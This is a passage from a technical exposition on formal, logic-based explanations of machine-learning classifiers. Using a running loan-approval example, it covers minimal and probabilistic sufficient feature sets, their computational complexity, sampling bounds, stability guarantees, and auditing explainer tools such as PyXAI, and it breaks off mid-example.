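In practice, programs find a smallest explanation with almost the same loop that lists all explanations. In step 1, the program chooses a hitting set with the fewest features possible, and it stops at the first sufficient candidate. That candidate is a smallest explanation because every sufficient set must hit all the contrastive sets found so far, and no smaller set does. The run for the loan applicant happened to choose a smallest hitting set in each round, so this version would have stopped in round 3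 with {A, I}.

Finding the smallest hitting set is also NP-hard, but this step involves only the lists of features, not the model. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), MaxSAT and MILP solvers handle it well in practice, and using contrastive sets is often faster than searching directly.

The size of each candidate is also a lower bound on the size of a smallest explanation. If the program runs out of time with a candidate of eight features, every sufficient set has at least eight. If the deletion algorithm has already returned a minimal explanation with nine, a smallest explanation can be at most one feature shorter, and the user may decide that finding it isn't worth the wait.

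The majority vote is a bad case for the hitting-set algorithm. The deletion algorithm finds an explanation with 11 features in 21 checks, and it happens to be a smallest one. To prove this, the hitting-set algorithm has to rule out every set of ten features. A contrastive set rules out only the candidates that share no feature with it. Each contrastive set here contains 11 of the 21 features, so it rules out just one set of ten, the features outside it. The program therefore has to collect all 352,716 contrastive sets before it tries a candidate with 11 features. A person can see the answer immediately because the features are interchangeable, and a program that treats the vote as a linear model also finds it quickly.

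For a decision tree, a simple greedy method finds an explanation whose size is within a known factor of the smallest. The program lists the contrastive sets and repeatedly fixes the feature that appears in the most sets that don't yet contain a fixed feature. By a standard result on hitting sets, the explanation has at most ln L + 1 times as many features as a smallest one, where L is the number of contrastive sets. With 1,000 sets, this factor is less than eight. Typical results may be much better, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

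### Features in every explanation, and features in none

Many questions about a prediction concern one feature and don't require a complete list of explanations. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as necessary if every minimal explanation contains it, relevant if at least one does, and irrelevant if none does. For the loan applicant, A is necessary and all four features are relevant. In the majority vote, all 21 features are relevant and none is necessary.

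A feature is necessary if every sufficient set contains it, and one sufficiency check can decide this. The program fixes all the other features and lets this one vary. If the class can change, the feature is necessary. If it can't, the other features are sufficient, so some minimal explanation omits this one. A necessary feature is thus the same as a contrastive set with one member. Finding all the necessary features among m takes m checks, each about as easy as a sufficiency check can be, because only one feature varies.

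Ignatiev and colleagues show how informative these features can be. They trained boosted trees to tell real handwritten digits from images generated by a neural network. For a real 6, many pixels near the edge of the image were contrastive sets on their own. Generated images sometimes have grey pixels at the edge, but real ones rarely do. The researchers concluded that the classifier relied on this defect. SHAP had also highlighted edge pixels, but its scores did not show why they mattered.

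Deciding whether a feature is relevant is harder. Freeing the applicant's savings alone doesn't change the decision, yet savings belong to {A, S, G}. To prove that a feature is relevant, we only need to find one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when the feature is removed. Every minimal explanation within that set must contain the feature, since otherwise the set would still be sufficient without it.

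Huang and colleagues use a SAT solver to search for such a set. The solver proposes a set that contains the feature in question, and the program tests it with and without that feature. The search for savings might go as follows:

| Proposed set | Sufficient? | Sufficient without S? | Condition on later proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| {S} | no | | include A, I or G |
| {A, S} | no | | include I or G |
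| {A, I, S} | yes | yes | leave out A or I |
| {A, S, G} | yes | no | none: S is relevant |

If the solver runs out of sets to propose, the feature is irrelevant.

How hard it is to decide whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it appears in some minimal explanation, depends on the model. For decision trees, it takes polynomial time. By the duality, a feature appears in some minimal explanation exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive set, and for a decision tree the program can list all of those sets and look for the feature. For monotone models, the problem is NP-hard, even though each sufficiency check takes only two evaluations of the model. Huang and colleagues place the problem in Σ₂ᵖ for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Marques-Silva reports that on random forests, the search by proposals is orders of magnitude faster than giving a solver the whole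 two-layer question at once.

Relevance matters most for protected features such as gender. A minimal explanation that leaves out gender doesn't show that gender is irrelevant, since another minimal explanation of the same prediction may contain it. Only a proof that gender is irrelevant rules this out, and the proof covers only that prediction.

### What each way of choosing loses

The usual choice is the explanation with the fewest features, which is the easiest to read. However, this rule doesn't break ties, and in the majority vote all 352,716 explanations tie. The shortest explanation also doesn't always cover the most inputs. It does when all features are yes/no, because each additional fixed feature halves the number of inputs covered. With other features it may not. For example, an explanation that fixes only a postcode area with 100 possible values covers 1% of the input space, while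 one that fixes three yes/no features covers 12.5%.

A user can also give each feature a weight and ask for the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. The only change to the hitting-set algorithm is that it chooses the candidate with the lowest total weight instead of the one with the fewest features. If income has weight 3 because it is private and the other features have weight 1 each, {A, S, G} has total weight 3 and {A, I} has total weight 4, so the applicant gets the longer explanation. A doctor could use weights to favor explanations based on symptoms she can check herself. But the result now depends on the weights as well as the model, and whoever sets them can keep an awkward feature out of the explanation by giving it a high weight.

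The order of features in the deletion algorithm can express preferences with less computation, but the algorithm doesn't weigh one feature against several others. It will keep a hundred additional features if that lets it drop the first one on the list.

All of these methods still return one explanation and say nothing about the rest. Scores that aggregate over all the minimal explanations try to fix this. In 2024 Gagan Biradar, Yacine Izza and others proposed three such scores, two of them adapted from measures of voting power. Formal feature attribution, from another group, gives each feature the share of minimal explanations that contain it, which ranks features in the same way as one of the three. For the loan applicant, these scores can be compared with the version of the Shapley value that uses sufficiency instead of averages:

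| Score | A | I | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of explanations that contain the feature | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each explanation splits one point equally among its features; average over explanations | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 divided by the size of the shortest explanation that contains the feature | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value based on sufficiency | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

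All four scores are zero for irrelevant features, which SHAP doesn't guarantee, but they differ for relevant ones. The first score rates income no higher than savings, although income can replace savings and guarantor together. The third rates income as high as a clean record, although only the clean record is necessary. Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their scores is the only one that satisfies a given list of desirable properties. This makes the choice of score clearer, but someone still has to decide which properties to require.

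The first score also changes when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose the bank starts accepting a pension fund in place of savings, and the applicant has one. She then has a third minimal explanation, consisting of A, the fund and G. Income's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the guarantor's rises to 2/3. The guarantor now outranks income, even though income's role in the rule has not changed.

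Every score of this kind also omits which features appear together in an explanation. Suppose one prediction has the minimal explanations {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another has {1, 3} and {2, 4}. All four features get the same score in both cases, but fixing features 1 and 2 guarantees only the first prediction. The features with the highest scores may not be sufficient together either. If the minimal explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {4, 5} and {4, 6}, features 1 and 4 each appear in half of them and every other feature in a quarter, but fixing features 1 and 4 does not guarantee the prediction. Treating the highest-scoring features as an explanation is the same mistake as with SHAP. Computing the first three scores exactly also generally requires a complete list of explanations. If the program stops early, the scores depend on which explanations it found first.

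Darwiche keeps the combinations by describing the complete reason for a decision, which is the most general condition that guarantees the decision and combines only the input's own feature values, using "and" and "or". For Lara it is "has diabetes, and is overweight or has blood type A". For the loan applicant with all four features it is the loan rule itself, A ∧ (I ∨ (S ∧ G)). For the majority vote it is "at least 11 of the 21 features are true", which replaces 352,716 explanations with one line. One can derive all the minimal explanations and all the minimal contrastive sets from the complete reason.

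The complete reason is no longer short when the model lacks such a simple structure, and Darwiche acknowledges that the formula can be too complex for people to interpret. His method also first compiles the classifier into a logical formula, which Marques-Silva considers a major limitation for large models. Where compilation is impossible, a program can still mark the necessary features in whatever explanation it returns, with one check per feature. The loan applicant would then learn that her clean record and her income were enough, and that something else could have replaced her income but not her clean record.

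## Accepting a high probability instead of certainty

A sufficient set has to preserve the class for every combination of the freed features, so one very unlikely combination can force many extra features into the explanation. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an extreme example of a linear classifier with 1,000 yes/no features. The first feature has weight 1,000, each of the others has weight 1, and the classifier answers "yes" if the weights of the true features add up to at least 1,250. When all the features are true, every minimal explanation consists of the first feature and 250 others. If fewer were fixed, the rest could all be false and the total would fall below 1,250.

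If we fix only the first feature and set each of the other 999 by a coin toss, the answer changes only if fewer than 250 tosses come up heads, which has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁴. So 250 of the 251 features are in the explanation to rule out a case that would practically never happen by chance.

The majority vote over 21 features is a milder case. Guaranteeing a "yes" takes 11 fixed "yes" votes, but 7 keep the answer at "yes" with probability 0.97 if the other 14 features vote at random.

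### The probability condition

A set X of features is δ-sufficient if, for an input x drawn at random from a stated distribution,

Pr( κ(x) = κ(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≥ δ

where the vertical line means "given that". In words, among the inputs that share the fixed values, a share of at least δ get the same class, with each input weighted by its probability. This share is the precision that Anchors estimates. Other names for such a set are δ-relevant set, δ-sufficient reason and weak probabilistic abductive explanation.

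With δ = 1 and finitely many inputs, the condition is ordinary sufficiency, except that inputs with probability zero don't count. A hard constraint on the inputs is therefore a special case, in which the distribution gives probability zero to every impossible input.

For the loan applicant with all four features, suppose that the features are independent and each is true with probability 1/2. The probabilities then follow from counting applications:

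| Features fixed at "true" | Applications that agree | Approved | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 5 | 0.3125 |
| {A} | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| {I} | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| {S} or {G} | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| {A, S} or {A, G} | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {A, I} | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| {A, S, G} | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With δ = 0.6, her clean record alone is enough. With δ = 0.7, the explanation needs a second feature, and any of the other three will do. With δ = 0.8, the only explanations are the two that guarantee approval with certainty.

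Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that even a tiny increase in δ can multiply the size of the smallest explanation by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features. Seeing the highest probability that each size can reach is therefore more informative than picking 0.95 by habit and getting one explanation.

Like explanations computed from a small sample, probable explanations of different decisions can contradict each other. With δ = 0.6, a clean record is enough to explain an approval, and having no savings is enough to explain a refusal, because the rule refuses three quarters of the applications without savings.

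### Why deletion can stop too early

Fixing another feature never breaks an absolute guarantee, but it can lower a probability. In the Shapley calculation for the applicant with a clean record and an income but no savings or guarantor, fixing her lack of savings after her clean record lowers the probability of approval from 5/8 to 1/2.

The deletion algorithm depends on the property that fails here. Suppose a classifier has two features, each of which can be a, b or c, and outputs 1 when both features are a or neither is. The input is (a, a), all nine inputs are equally likely, and δ is 0.5.

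| Features fixed at a | Inputs that agree | Class 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 5 | 5/9 |
| first | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| second | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm starts with both features fixed. Freeing either one lowers the probability to 1/3, so the algorithm fixes that feature again and ends with both fixed. But the empty set is δ-sufficient. To find it, the algorithm would have to free both features at once.

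Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call a δ-sufficient set locally minimal if dropping any single feature brings the probability below δ, and minimal if none of its proper subsets is δ-sufficient. When the guarantee is absolute, every locally minimal set is also minimal. When the guarantee is only probabilistic, this may not hold, so a program may have to consider every subset of a set to confirm that it is minimal.

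A single pass of the deletion algorithm doesn't even guarantee local minimality, although Izza and colleagues present it as a way to compute locally minimal sets. Imagine a club that admits guests who have a ticket and who are either members or carry no bag. A member with a ticket and a bag gets in. Let δ be 0.7, and let the algorithm try to free membership first, then the bag, then the ticket:

1. With membership free, a guest with a ticket and a bag gets in half the time, so membership stays fixed.
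2. With the bag free, a member with a ticket always gets in, so the bag stays free.
3. With the ticket free as well, a member gets in half the time, so the ticket stays fixed.

The result is membership and ticket. With the bag free, however, the ticket alone gives a probability of 0.75, so the program could now drop membership. Repeating the pass until it frees nothing more solves this. Every pass but the last frees at least one feature, so the number of passes is at most one more than the number of features.

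### A weaker guarantee that is harder to compute

One counterexample is enough to show that a set is not sufficient, but checking whether a set is δ-sufficient requires determining how common the counterexamples are. Such questions belong to the complexity class PP, whose problems ask whether more than half of all possible assignments have some property. Finding a δ-sufficient set with at most k features also involves a choice among sets, as in NP. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019; revised version published 2021) proves that, for any δ of at least 1/2 and less than 1, this combined problem is as hard as any problem in NP with an oracle for PP.

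Finding an approximately smallest set is also hard. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d whenever the smallest set isn't empty, so this result rules out nearly every useful guarantee about length. Allowing a tolerance in the probability helps more. If the program only has to distinguish sets whose probability is clearly above δ from those clearly below it, random sampling can replace the exact count, though choosing among sets is still hard.

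That choice is hard even for decision trees, where the count is easy. Every input follows exactly one path, so a program can compute the probability of each path and add up those that end in the right class. In the tree for the loan rule, with only A fixed, the three paths to approval have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 0.625. Arenas, Barceló, Romero Orth and Subercaseaux proved in 2022 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal δ-sufficient set for a decision tree when δ is below 1. When δ is 1, which means certainty, one pass of the deletion algorithm finds such a set.

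In 2023 Kozachinskiy showed that approximating the smallest set for a tree is also hard. Subercaseaux and colleagues extended his result to programs that may miss δ by a small tolerance. This relies on the assumption that no algorithm solves SAT in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. That assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty largely disappears if the question is about the whole model. They call a set of features globally δ-sufficient if the probability in the definition is at least δ on average over all inputs. This average is the chance that two random inputs that agree on the fixed features get the same class. Fixing another feature splits each group of matching inputs into smaller groups whose classes are, on average, at least as uniform, so the average can't fall. In the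 example with the values a, b and c, it rises from 0.51 with no features fixed to 0.56 with one and 1 with both. For the input (a, a) alone, the probability falls from 0.56 to 0.33 before it reaches 1.

Deletion therefore finds minimal global sets. If the distribution is a fixed data set, deletion takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly. When the features are independent, the average has a second property, supermodularity, which means that fixing a given feature raises the average at least as much when more features are already fixed. Bassan and colleagues use both properties to bound how far the result of a greedy search can be from the smallest global set.

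For a single input, neither property holds. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method for neural networks or tree ensembles can guarantee a set whose size is within any bounded factor of the smallest possible, even if the data set has only one row.

The easier question has a different answer, because {A} is globally 0.75-sufficient for the loan rule, with an average probability of 0.77. That average includes all the applicants with arrears, for whom the decision is certain. For the approved applicant who asked, the probability is only 0.625.

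### Trees, forests and small networks

Locally minimal sets are usually good enough in practice. Izza and colleagues tested up to 500 predictions per data set on decision trees with up to 3,261 nodes, treating all feature values as independent and equally likely. They started from the features on the path, freed the least influential first, and then used a solver to check whether any smaller part of the result was also δ-sufficient. The table gives the average number of features:

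| Data set | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 | Truly minimal at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 96.4% |
| Dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Chess endgames | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 99.0% |
| Letters | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 100% |
| Soybean diseases | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 98.5% |
| Spambase | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 100% |

Each set took about a hundredth of a second or less to find on average. Finding a smallest set with a solver took up to 18 seconds on average and saved at most 0.2 features. Deletion does fail for trees, but rarely. In the table, however, only Spambase and perhaps the chess data gained much from giving up certainty.

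For naive Bayes classifiers, Izza and colleagues round each feature's contribution to a whole number and count how many combinations reach each total, adding one feature at a time. Suppose four features each contribute 1, 2 or 3 and the classifier needs a total of at least 8. The program counts the combinations for one feature, then two, three and four, and finds that 50 of the 81 qualify. On mushroom data, the method reduced the average explanation from 10.7 features to 3.6 at δ = 0.90.

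Larger models rule out exact counting. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, estimate the probabilities instead. For random forests they draw random inputs. They start from a minimal explanation, which guarantees the class with certainty, and free further features as long as the estimate stays at 0.95 or above. Some of their averages are:

| Data set (features) | Certain | At 0.95 | Estimated probability |
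|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (21) | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| Ionosphere (34) | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| Soybean diseases (35) | 15.6 | 8.9 | 0.97 |
| Recidivism (15) | 7.9 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Parity (10) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 |

The reductions are much larger than for single trees, and no data set took more than seven seconds per prediction on average. The parity data are an exception, because relaxing the guarantee shortens an explanation only where counterexamples are rare. A parity function answers "yes" when an odd number of the features it uses are true. If even one of these features is left free, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so for any δ above 0.5 the probabilistic explanation has to be as long as the certain one.

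One experiment used an approximate model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has, on binarized neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. At a probability threshold of 0.99, explanations shrank from 19–30 pixels to 9–13. The average time per image ranged from half a minute to almost six minutes, and for the digits 0 and 8 the counter timed out in 11 of 100 tests.

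### Linear models

Linear models also allow a guarantee about the explanation's length. Subercaseaux and colleagues assume yes/no features that are independent and equally likely to be true or false. They score each feature by the absolute value of its weight, with a minus sign if the feature's current value works against the prediction. For every k, the k features with the highest scores then form the best set of that size.

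In their example, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and the model answers "yes" when the total is at least 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a total of 6, and the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. With nothing fixed, the probability of "yes" is 1/4. Fixing feature 1 raises it to 1/2, also fixing feature 3 raises it to 7/8, and also fixing feature 4 raises it to 1. With δ = 0.8, the smallest set is therefore features 1 and 3.

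The order determines which features to fix but not how many, because computing the probability exactly is intractable even for a linear model. Sampling gives an estimate, but it can't reliably show whether a set reaches δ when the set's true probability is almost exactly δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this by replacing δ with a number chosen at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, which is unlikely to fall very close to one of the few probabilities that the search has to compare. Their program then returns a set that, with high probability, is a smallest one for the new threshold. They argue that a customer will not care whether an explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of similar applicants. A bank that must not promise too much can aim slightly above δ.

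The method runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. With 500 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% risk of failure, the formula requires more than a hundred million samples for each set that the program compares, which the paper acknowledges is already a lot of computation. The ordering also fails if some features are more often true than others. For that case the paper proves a weaker but still useful result, that every locally minimal set for a linear model is also minimal as long as the features are independent.

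### Learning the distribution from data

The methods above for trees, forests, small networks and linear models treat the features as independent and their values as equally likely. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) instead learn the distribution of the features from data. They represent it as a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can express dependencies between features and still compute many probabilities quickly and exactly.

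Even with such a model, the probability of keeping the class is hard to compute. The classifier's average score over the matching inputs is easier, and it gives a lower bound:

Pr(same class) > (E − t) / (U − t)

Here E is the average score, t is the threshold for the class, and U is the highest score that any matching input can get. This holds because inputs that lose the class score less than t, and the others score at most U. If t = 0.5, U = 1 and E = 0.95, more than 90% of the matching inputs keep the class.

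The user chooses a maximum size, and the program searches for the set with the highest average score, keeping several candidates as it adds features. The search is heuristic, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best set. On census data with eleven features, certainty required 4.3 features on average, while two were enough for a probability of 0.95. For boosted trees that distinguish the digits 3 and 5, ten pixels gave a probability of 0.99.

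Wang and colleagues also checked Anchors against the learned distribution. On the digits, its rules kept the class with a probability of 0.66, well below the target of 0.95. On the census data, they reached 0.98. With the same number of pixels as the Anchors rules, the new method's sets reached 0.86 on the digits, so Anchors fell short partly because it chose worse pixels and partly because it chose too few.

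### How many samples an estimate needs

Anyone who can query a model and draw inputs from the distribution can estimate the probability for a given set. Fix the features in the set, draw the others N times, and record how often the class stays the same. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that the recorded share is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − α if

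N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, N is 738 samples, regardless of the number of features or the type of model. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 25 times as many.

The formula applies to one set that the user chose before drawing the samples. A program that estimates 1,000 sets and reports the best one tends to pick a set whose estimate is too high by luck. To keep the chance of any error among all 1,000 at 5%, the program can limit the chance of error for each set to 0.005%, which raises N to about 2,120 per set.

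Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva apply the same correction to the deletion algorithm by dividing the permitted error among its tests. With 57 features, each test needs 1,547 samples, or about 88,000 in all, which is practical for a fast model.

If the program accepts a set whenever the estimate reaches 0.95, a margin of error of 0.05 supports only the claim that the true probability is at least 0.90. To claim 0.95, the user needs an estimate of at least 0.95 plus the margin. Testing a single set chosen in advance takes fewer samples. If the true probability were below 0.95, the chance that 59 random inputs all keep the class would be below 5%, so 59 samples with no change of class support the claim of at least 0.95 at 95% confidence.

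An approximate model counter bounds the relative error instead, for example to a factor of 1.05. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva correctly call this the stronger guarantee, but for probabilities near 1 it hardly differs from an absolute margin of 0.05. The gain would be larger if the program counted the counterexamples, since a 5% relative error in a failure rate of 0.01 is only 0.0005.

These calculations involve two percentages that are easy to confuse. The threshold δ is the share of matching inputs that the model must assign to the same class. The confidence is the share of repeated sampling runs in which the estimate would fall within the margin of error. More samples raise the confidence or shrink the margin, but they don't change the set's true probability. For the loan applicant, a million samples would only give a more precise estimate of {A}'s probability, which is 0.625. Some papers,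 including *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, use δ for the permitted error of the estimate and another letter for the threshold.

### How the distribution changes the answer

The probability of 0.625 for {A} came from the assumption that half of all applicants have a sufficient income. At a bank where 90% do, and the other features are distributed as before, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925. At a bank where only 20% do, it is 0.4. With δ = 0.9, {A} alone is enough to explain the decision at the first bank, but the explanation needs more features at the second, even though the rule and the applicant are the same.

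Dependencies between features also affect the probability. Suppose half of all applicants have a sufficient income, but 80% of those with a clean record do. The definition covers only applicants who match the explanation, here those with a clean record, so the probability for {A} is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. A program that fixes A and shuffles the other columns of the table, as if those features were independent of A, will report 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Both numbers can be useful, but anyone giving an explanation has to state which one they are reporting.

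Each of the usual choices of distribution affects what the probability means. The uniform distribution is simple and reproducible, but for images nearly all its samples look like random noise, so the probability mostly describes how the network classifies noise. A learned distribution is more realistic, but the guarantee is then only as good as the learned model. Using the rows of a data set directly avoids modelling, but when several features are fixed, the only matching row may be the applicant's own, which makes the probability 1 only because there are no other cases.

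When a model predicts one class for most inputs, the empty set of features can explain that prediction. For example, if a fraud detector passes 99% of all transactions, then at δ = 0.95 the empty set explains every transaction it passes. The explanation is correct, but it reflects only how rarely the detector flags a transaction. Comparing a set's probability with the probability for the empty set shows how much the fixed features contribute.

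An explanation can also hold with high probability overall but fail for a particular group. At the bank where 90% have an income, a clean record leads to approval with probability 0.925, and all the exceptions are people without an income. The rule approves only a quarter of applicants with a clean record and no income. The probability also doesn't apply to inputs that someone chose deliberately, since an attacker can submit only exceptions. An absolute guarantee over a restricted range of inputs addresses either concern better than a high probability over all inputs.

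### Stability guarantees

Another line of work guarantees a different property of selected features, called stability. Suppose an attribution method such as LIME or SHAP has selected 200 of the 784 pixels in an image. The model then classifies the image with the other pixels masked, for example by making them black. The selection is stable with radius r if restoring any r or fewer of the masked pixels to their original values leaves that class unchanged. The idea is that a good selection already contains what matters, so revealing a few more pixels should not change the class.

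Checking every combination of features is usually impossible, so in 2023 Anton Xue, Rajeev Alur and Eric Wong changed the classifier instead. Their smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability λ and masks it otherwise, and averages the original model's scores. Revealing one more feature affects only the share λ of copies that keep it, so it changes each class score, measured from 0 to 1, by at most λ. The winning class's lead therefore shrinks by at most 2λ per revealed feature. If λ is 1/8 and the winner leads by 0.6, any two features can be revealed without changing the class, but a third might change it. A smaller λ extends the guarantee to more revealed features, but the classifier then uses less of each input and may be less accurate.

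In 2025, Helen Jin, Xue and colleagues replaced the absolute requirement with the probability that the class stays the same when up to r randomly chosen features are restored. They estimate this probability using only queries to the original model, without smoothing. By Hoeffding's bound, 738 samples are again enough for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence.

Stability covers far fewer inputs than sufficiency. A returning pixel can only take its value in the original image, so each unselected pixel has two possible values, masked or original. With 584 unselected pixels and a radius of 2, stability covers 170,821 images, whereas sufficiency would cover every combination of brightness values for those pixels. The two guarantees coincide only in special cases. One is the loan applicant who has all four features, with "false" as the mask, because each feature's masked and original values are then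 its only possible values. A selection that leads to approval and is stable however many features return is therefore also a sufficient set.

A second difference is that the 2023 guarantee holds for the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply to decisions a company makes with the original model. The 2025 guarantee does apply to the original model, but a stability of 0.95 means only that the class stays the same for 95% of the random choices of which features to reveal. That figure doesn't apply to another person whose features have different values.

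## Checking the explanation and the program that produced it

The deletion algorithm provably returns a minimal explanation, but the proof doesn't rule out bugs in a program that implements it. The program has to read a model file, translate the model into constraints, call a solver and turn the answer back into feature names. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a wrong explanation that looks correct. Marques-Silva acknowledges in his 2026 overview that formal guarantees matter only if someone can check the explainers for bugs, and that bugs have been found in publicly available explainers. A single explanation is much easier to check than the program that produced it.

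### Auditing one explanation

The auditor first needs to know exactly which features the explanation fixes, which version of the model it describes, and which inputs the guarantee covers. Suppose the bank claims that {A, I} is a minimal explanation for approving the applicant with all four features (1111, in the order A, I, S, G), and that the guarantee covers all sixteen possible applications.

To search for a counterexample, the auditor holds A and I at 1, varies the other inputs, and runs the deployed model on each resulting application. There are only four such applications: 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. The rule approves all four, which proves that the set is sufficient.

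A larger model has too many matching inputs to test them all, and random trials find only common counterexamples. If one matching input in 1,024 gets a different class, 50 random trials have less than a 5% chance of finding it. The checking function in PyXAI, a Python library that explains tree-based models, begins with 50 random trials by default. In an example on PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons* documentation page, the function returns "None" for an explanation from the COMPAS data, meaning the check was inconclusive.

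Targeted searches work better. The auditor can take real cases from another class, overwrite the fixed features with the explained input's values, and run the model again. For neural networks, the auditor can also use programs that search for adversarial examples. One counterexample refutes the explanation, and a single run of the model confirms it. Finding none does not prove the explanation correct. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) reports that checking a set of features against a sample takes time proportional to the sample's size, while checking it against the whole input space is co-NP-complete.

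**A second solver or a checked proof can confirm sufficiency.** The auditor should give the first program's set to the second program's sufficiency check, rather than compare the sets the two programs return. One program may return {A, I} and the other {A, S, G}, and both sets can be correct.

Several programs could serve as the second program for tree ensembles. *PyXAI* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) mentions XPlainer, which uses an SMT solver, and XReason, which uses MaxSAT. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* presents another method and compares how often it and PyXAI finished in time on 20 public data sets. The second program must also do its own translation of the model, because if both solvers receive the same faulty formula, they will agree on the same wrong answer.

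**Confirm minimality with one counterexample per fixed feature.** For each feature in the explanation, the auditor needs an input that agrees with the explained one on all the other fixed features but gets a different class:

| Feature to free | Feature still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | 0111 | decline |
| I | A | 1000 | decline |

Two runs of the model confirm the table. A counterexample showing that income is needed has to change income along with savings, the guarantor, or both. An auditor who changed only income would test 1011, see an approval, and wrongly conclude that income was unnecessary.

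Minimality is the easy part to check, because one run of the model on each counterexample shows that the corresponding feature is needed. An explanation with 200 pixels takes 200 runs, which a network can finish in seconds. Finding the counterexamples can be hard, but with an exact solver the deletion algorithm has already found one for each feature it fixed again, so the program only has to save them.

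Sufficiency has no such shortcut, because it is a claim about every matching input. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that the full check for forests combines an NP question with a co-NP one. The counterexamples settle the NP question, so only sufficiency, the co-NP question, still needs a solver.

The set should be called minimal only if every feature comes with a counterexample. If the set turns out not to be sufficient, the auditor can repair it instead of discarding it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used a logical encoding of boosted trees to test and correct explanations from heuristic tools.

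### The PyXAI dispute

Audemard and colleagues promise explanations that reflect "the exact behaviour of the model". They criticise LIME, SHAP and Anchors because two inputs can share an explanation and still get different predictions. In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (November 2025), Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva tested PyXAI against the same standard and reported incorrect explanations on most of the data sets they tested. Some of these four researchers are developers of XReason, so both sides have a stake in the outcome.

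*Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* checked PyXAI's output against the formal definitions and counted failures by type. Some sets of features were not sufficient, and others were sufficient but not minimal. The paper tested contrastive sets the same way. PyXAI's developers responded in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, where they describe the insufficient sets as infrequent and the non-minimal ones as numerous.

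They confirmed one bug, in how PyXAI implemented the rule for tied votes, which can occur when a two-class forest has an even number of trees. The loan forest shows how a tie can lead to a false guarantee. Its first tree votes to approve if A and I hold, its second if A, S and G hold, and its third always. If we add a fourth tree that always votes to decline, and count a tie as a decline, the forest approves only 1111, with three votes out of four. The applicant's only explanation then contains all four features.

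Suppose the explainer accepts a counterexample only if more than half the trees vote to decline. The lecture slides *PyXAI* (Audemard, Marquis and colleagues, 2026) present an encoding of this form, which is correct for the three-tree forest in their example. With four trees and {A, I} fixed, at most two trees can vote to decline, so the solver finds no counterexample and the program reports that {A, I} is sufficient. But the deployed forest declines 1100 on a two-two tie.

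The developers expect such errors to be rarer in forests with more trees. That is plausible for a randomly chosen input, but a guarantee covers every matching input, so a single tie can make it false. The deletion algorithm makes ties more likely to matter because it keeps freeing features until the prediction barely holds in the worst case. In a two-class forest with one vote per tree, using an odd number of trees prevents ties.

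The developers attribute most of the other discrepancies to a different definition. Huang and his co-authors fix features at their exact values. PyXAI looks for a minimal set of the conditions that appear in the trees, such as "over 5", so its explanations cover ranges. The developers illustrate the difference with a model that decides whether a patient can have a medication:

approve = (age > 5 and age ≤ 30) or (age > 5 and not vaccinated)

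The patient is 25 and unvaccinated. Fixing her age at 25 guarantees approval whether or not she is vaccinated, so {age} is sufficient. Fixing only her vaccination status is not, because she could then be three years old. With exact values, {age} is therefore the only minimal explanation. With conditions there are two:

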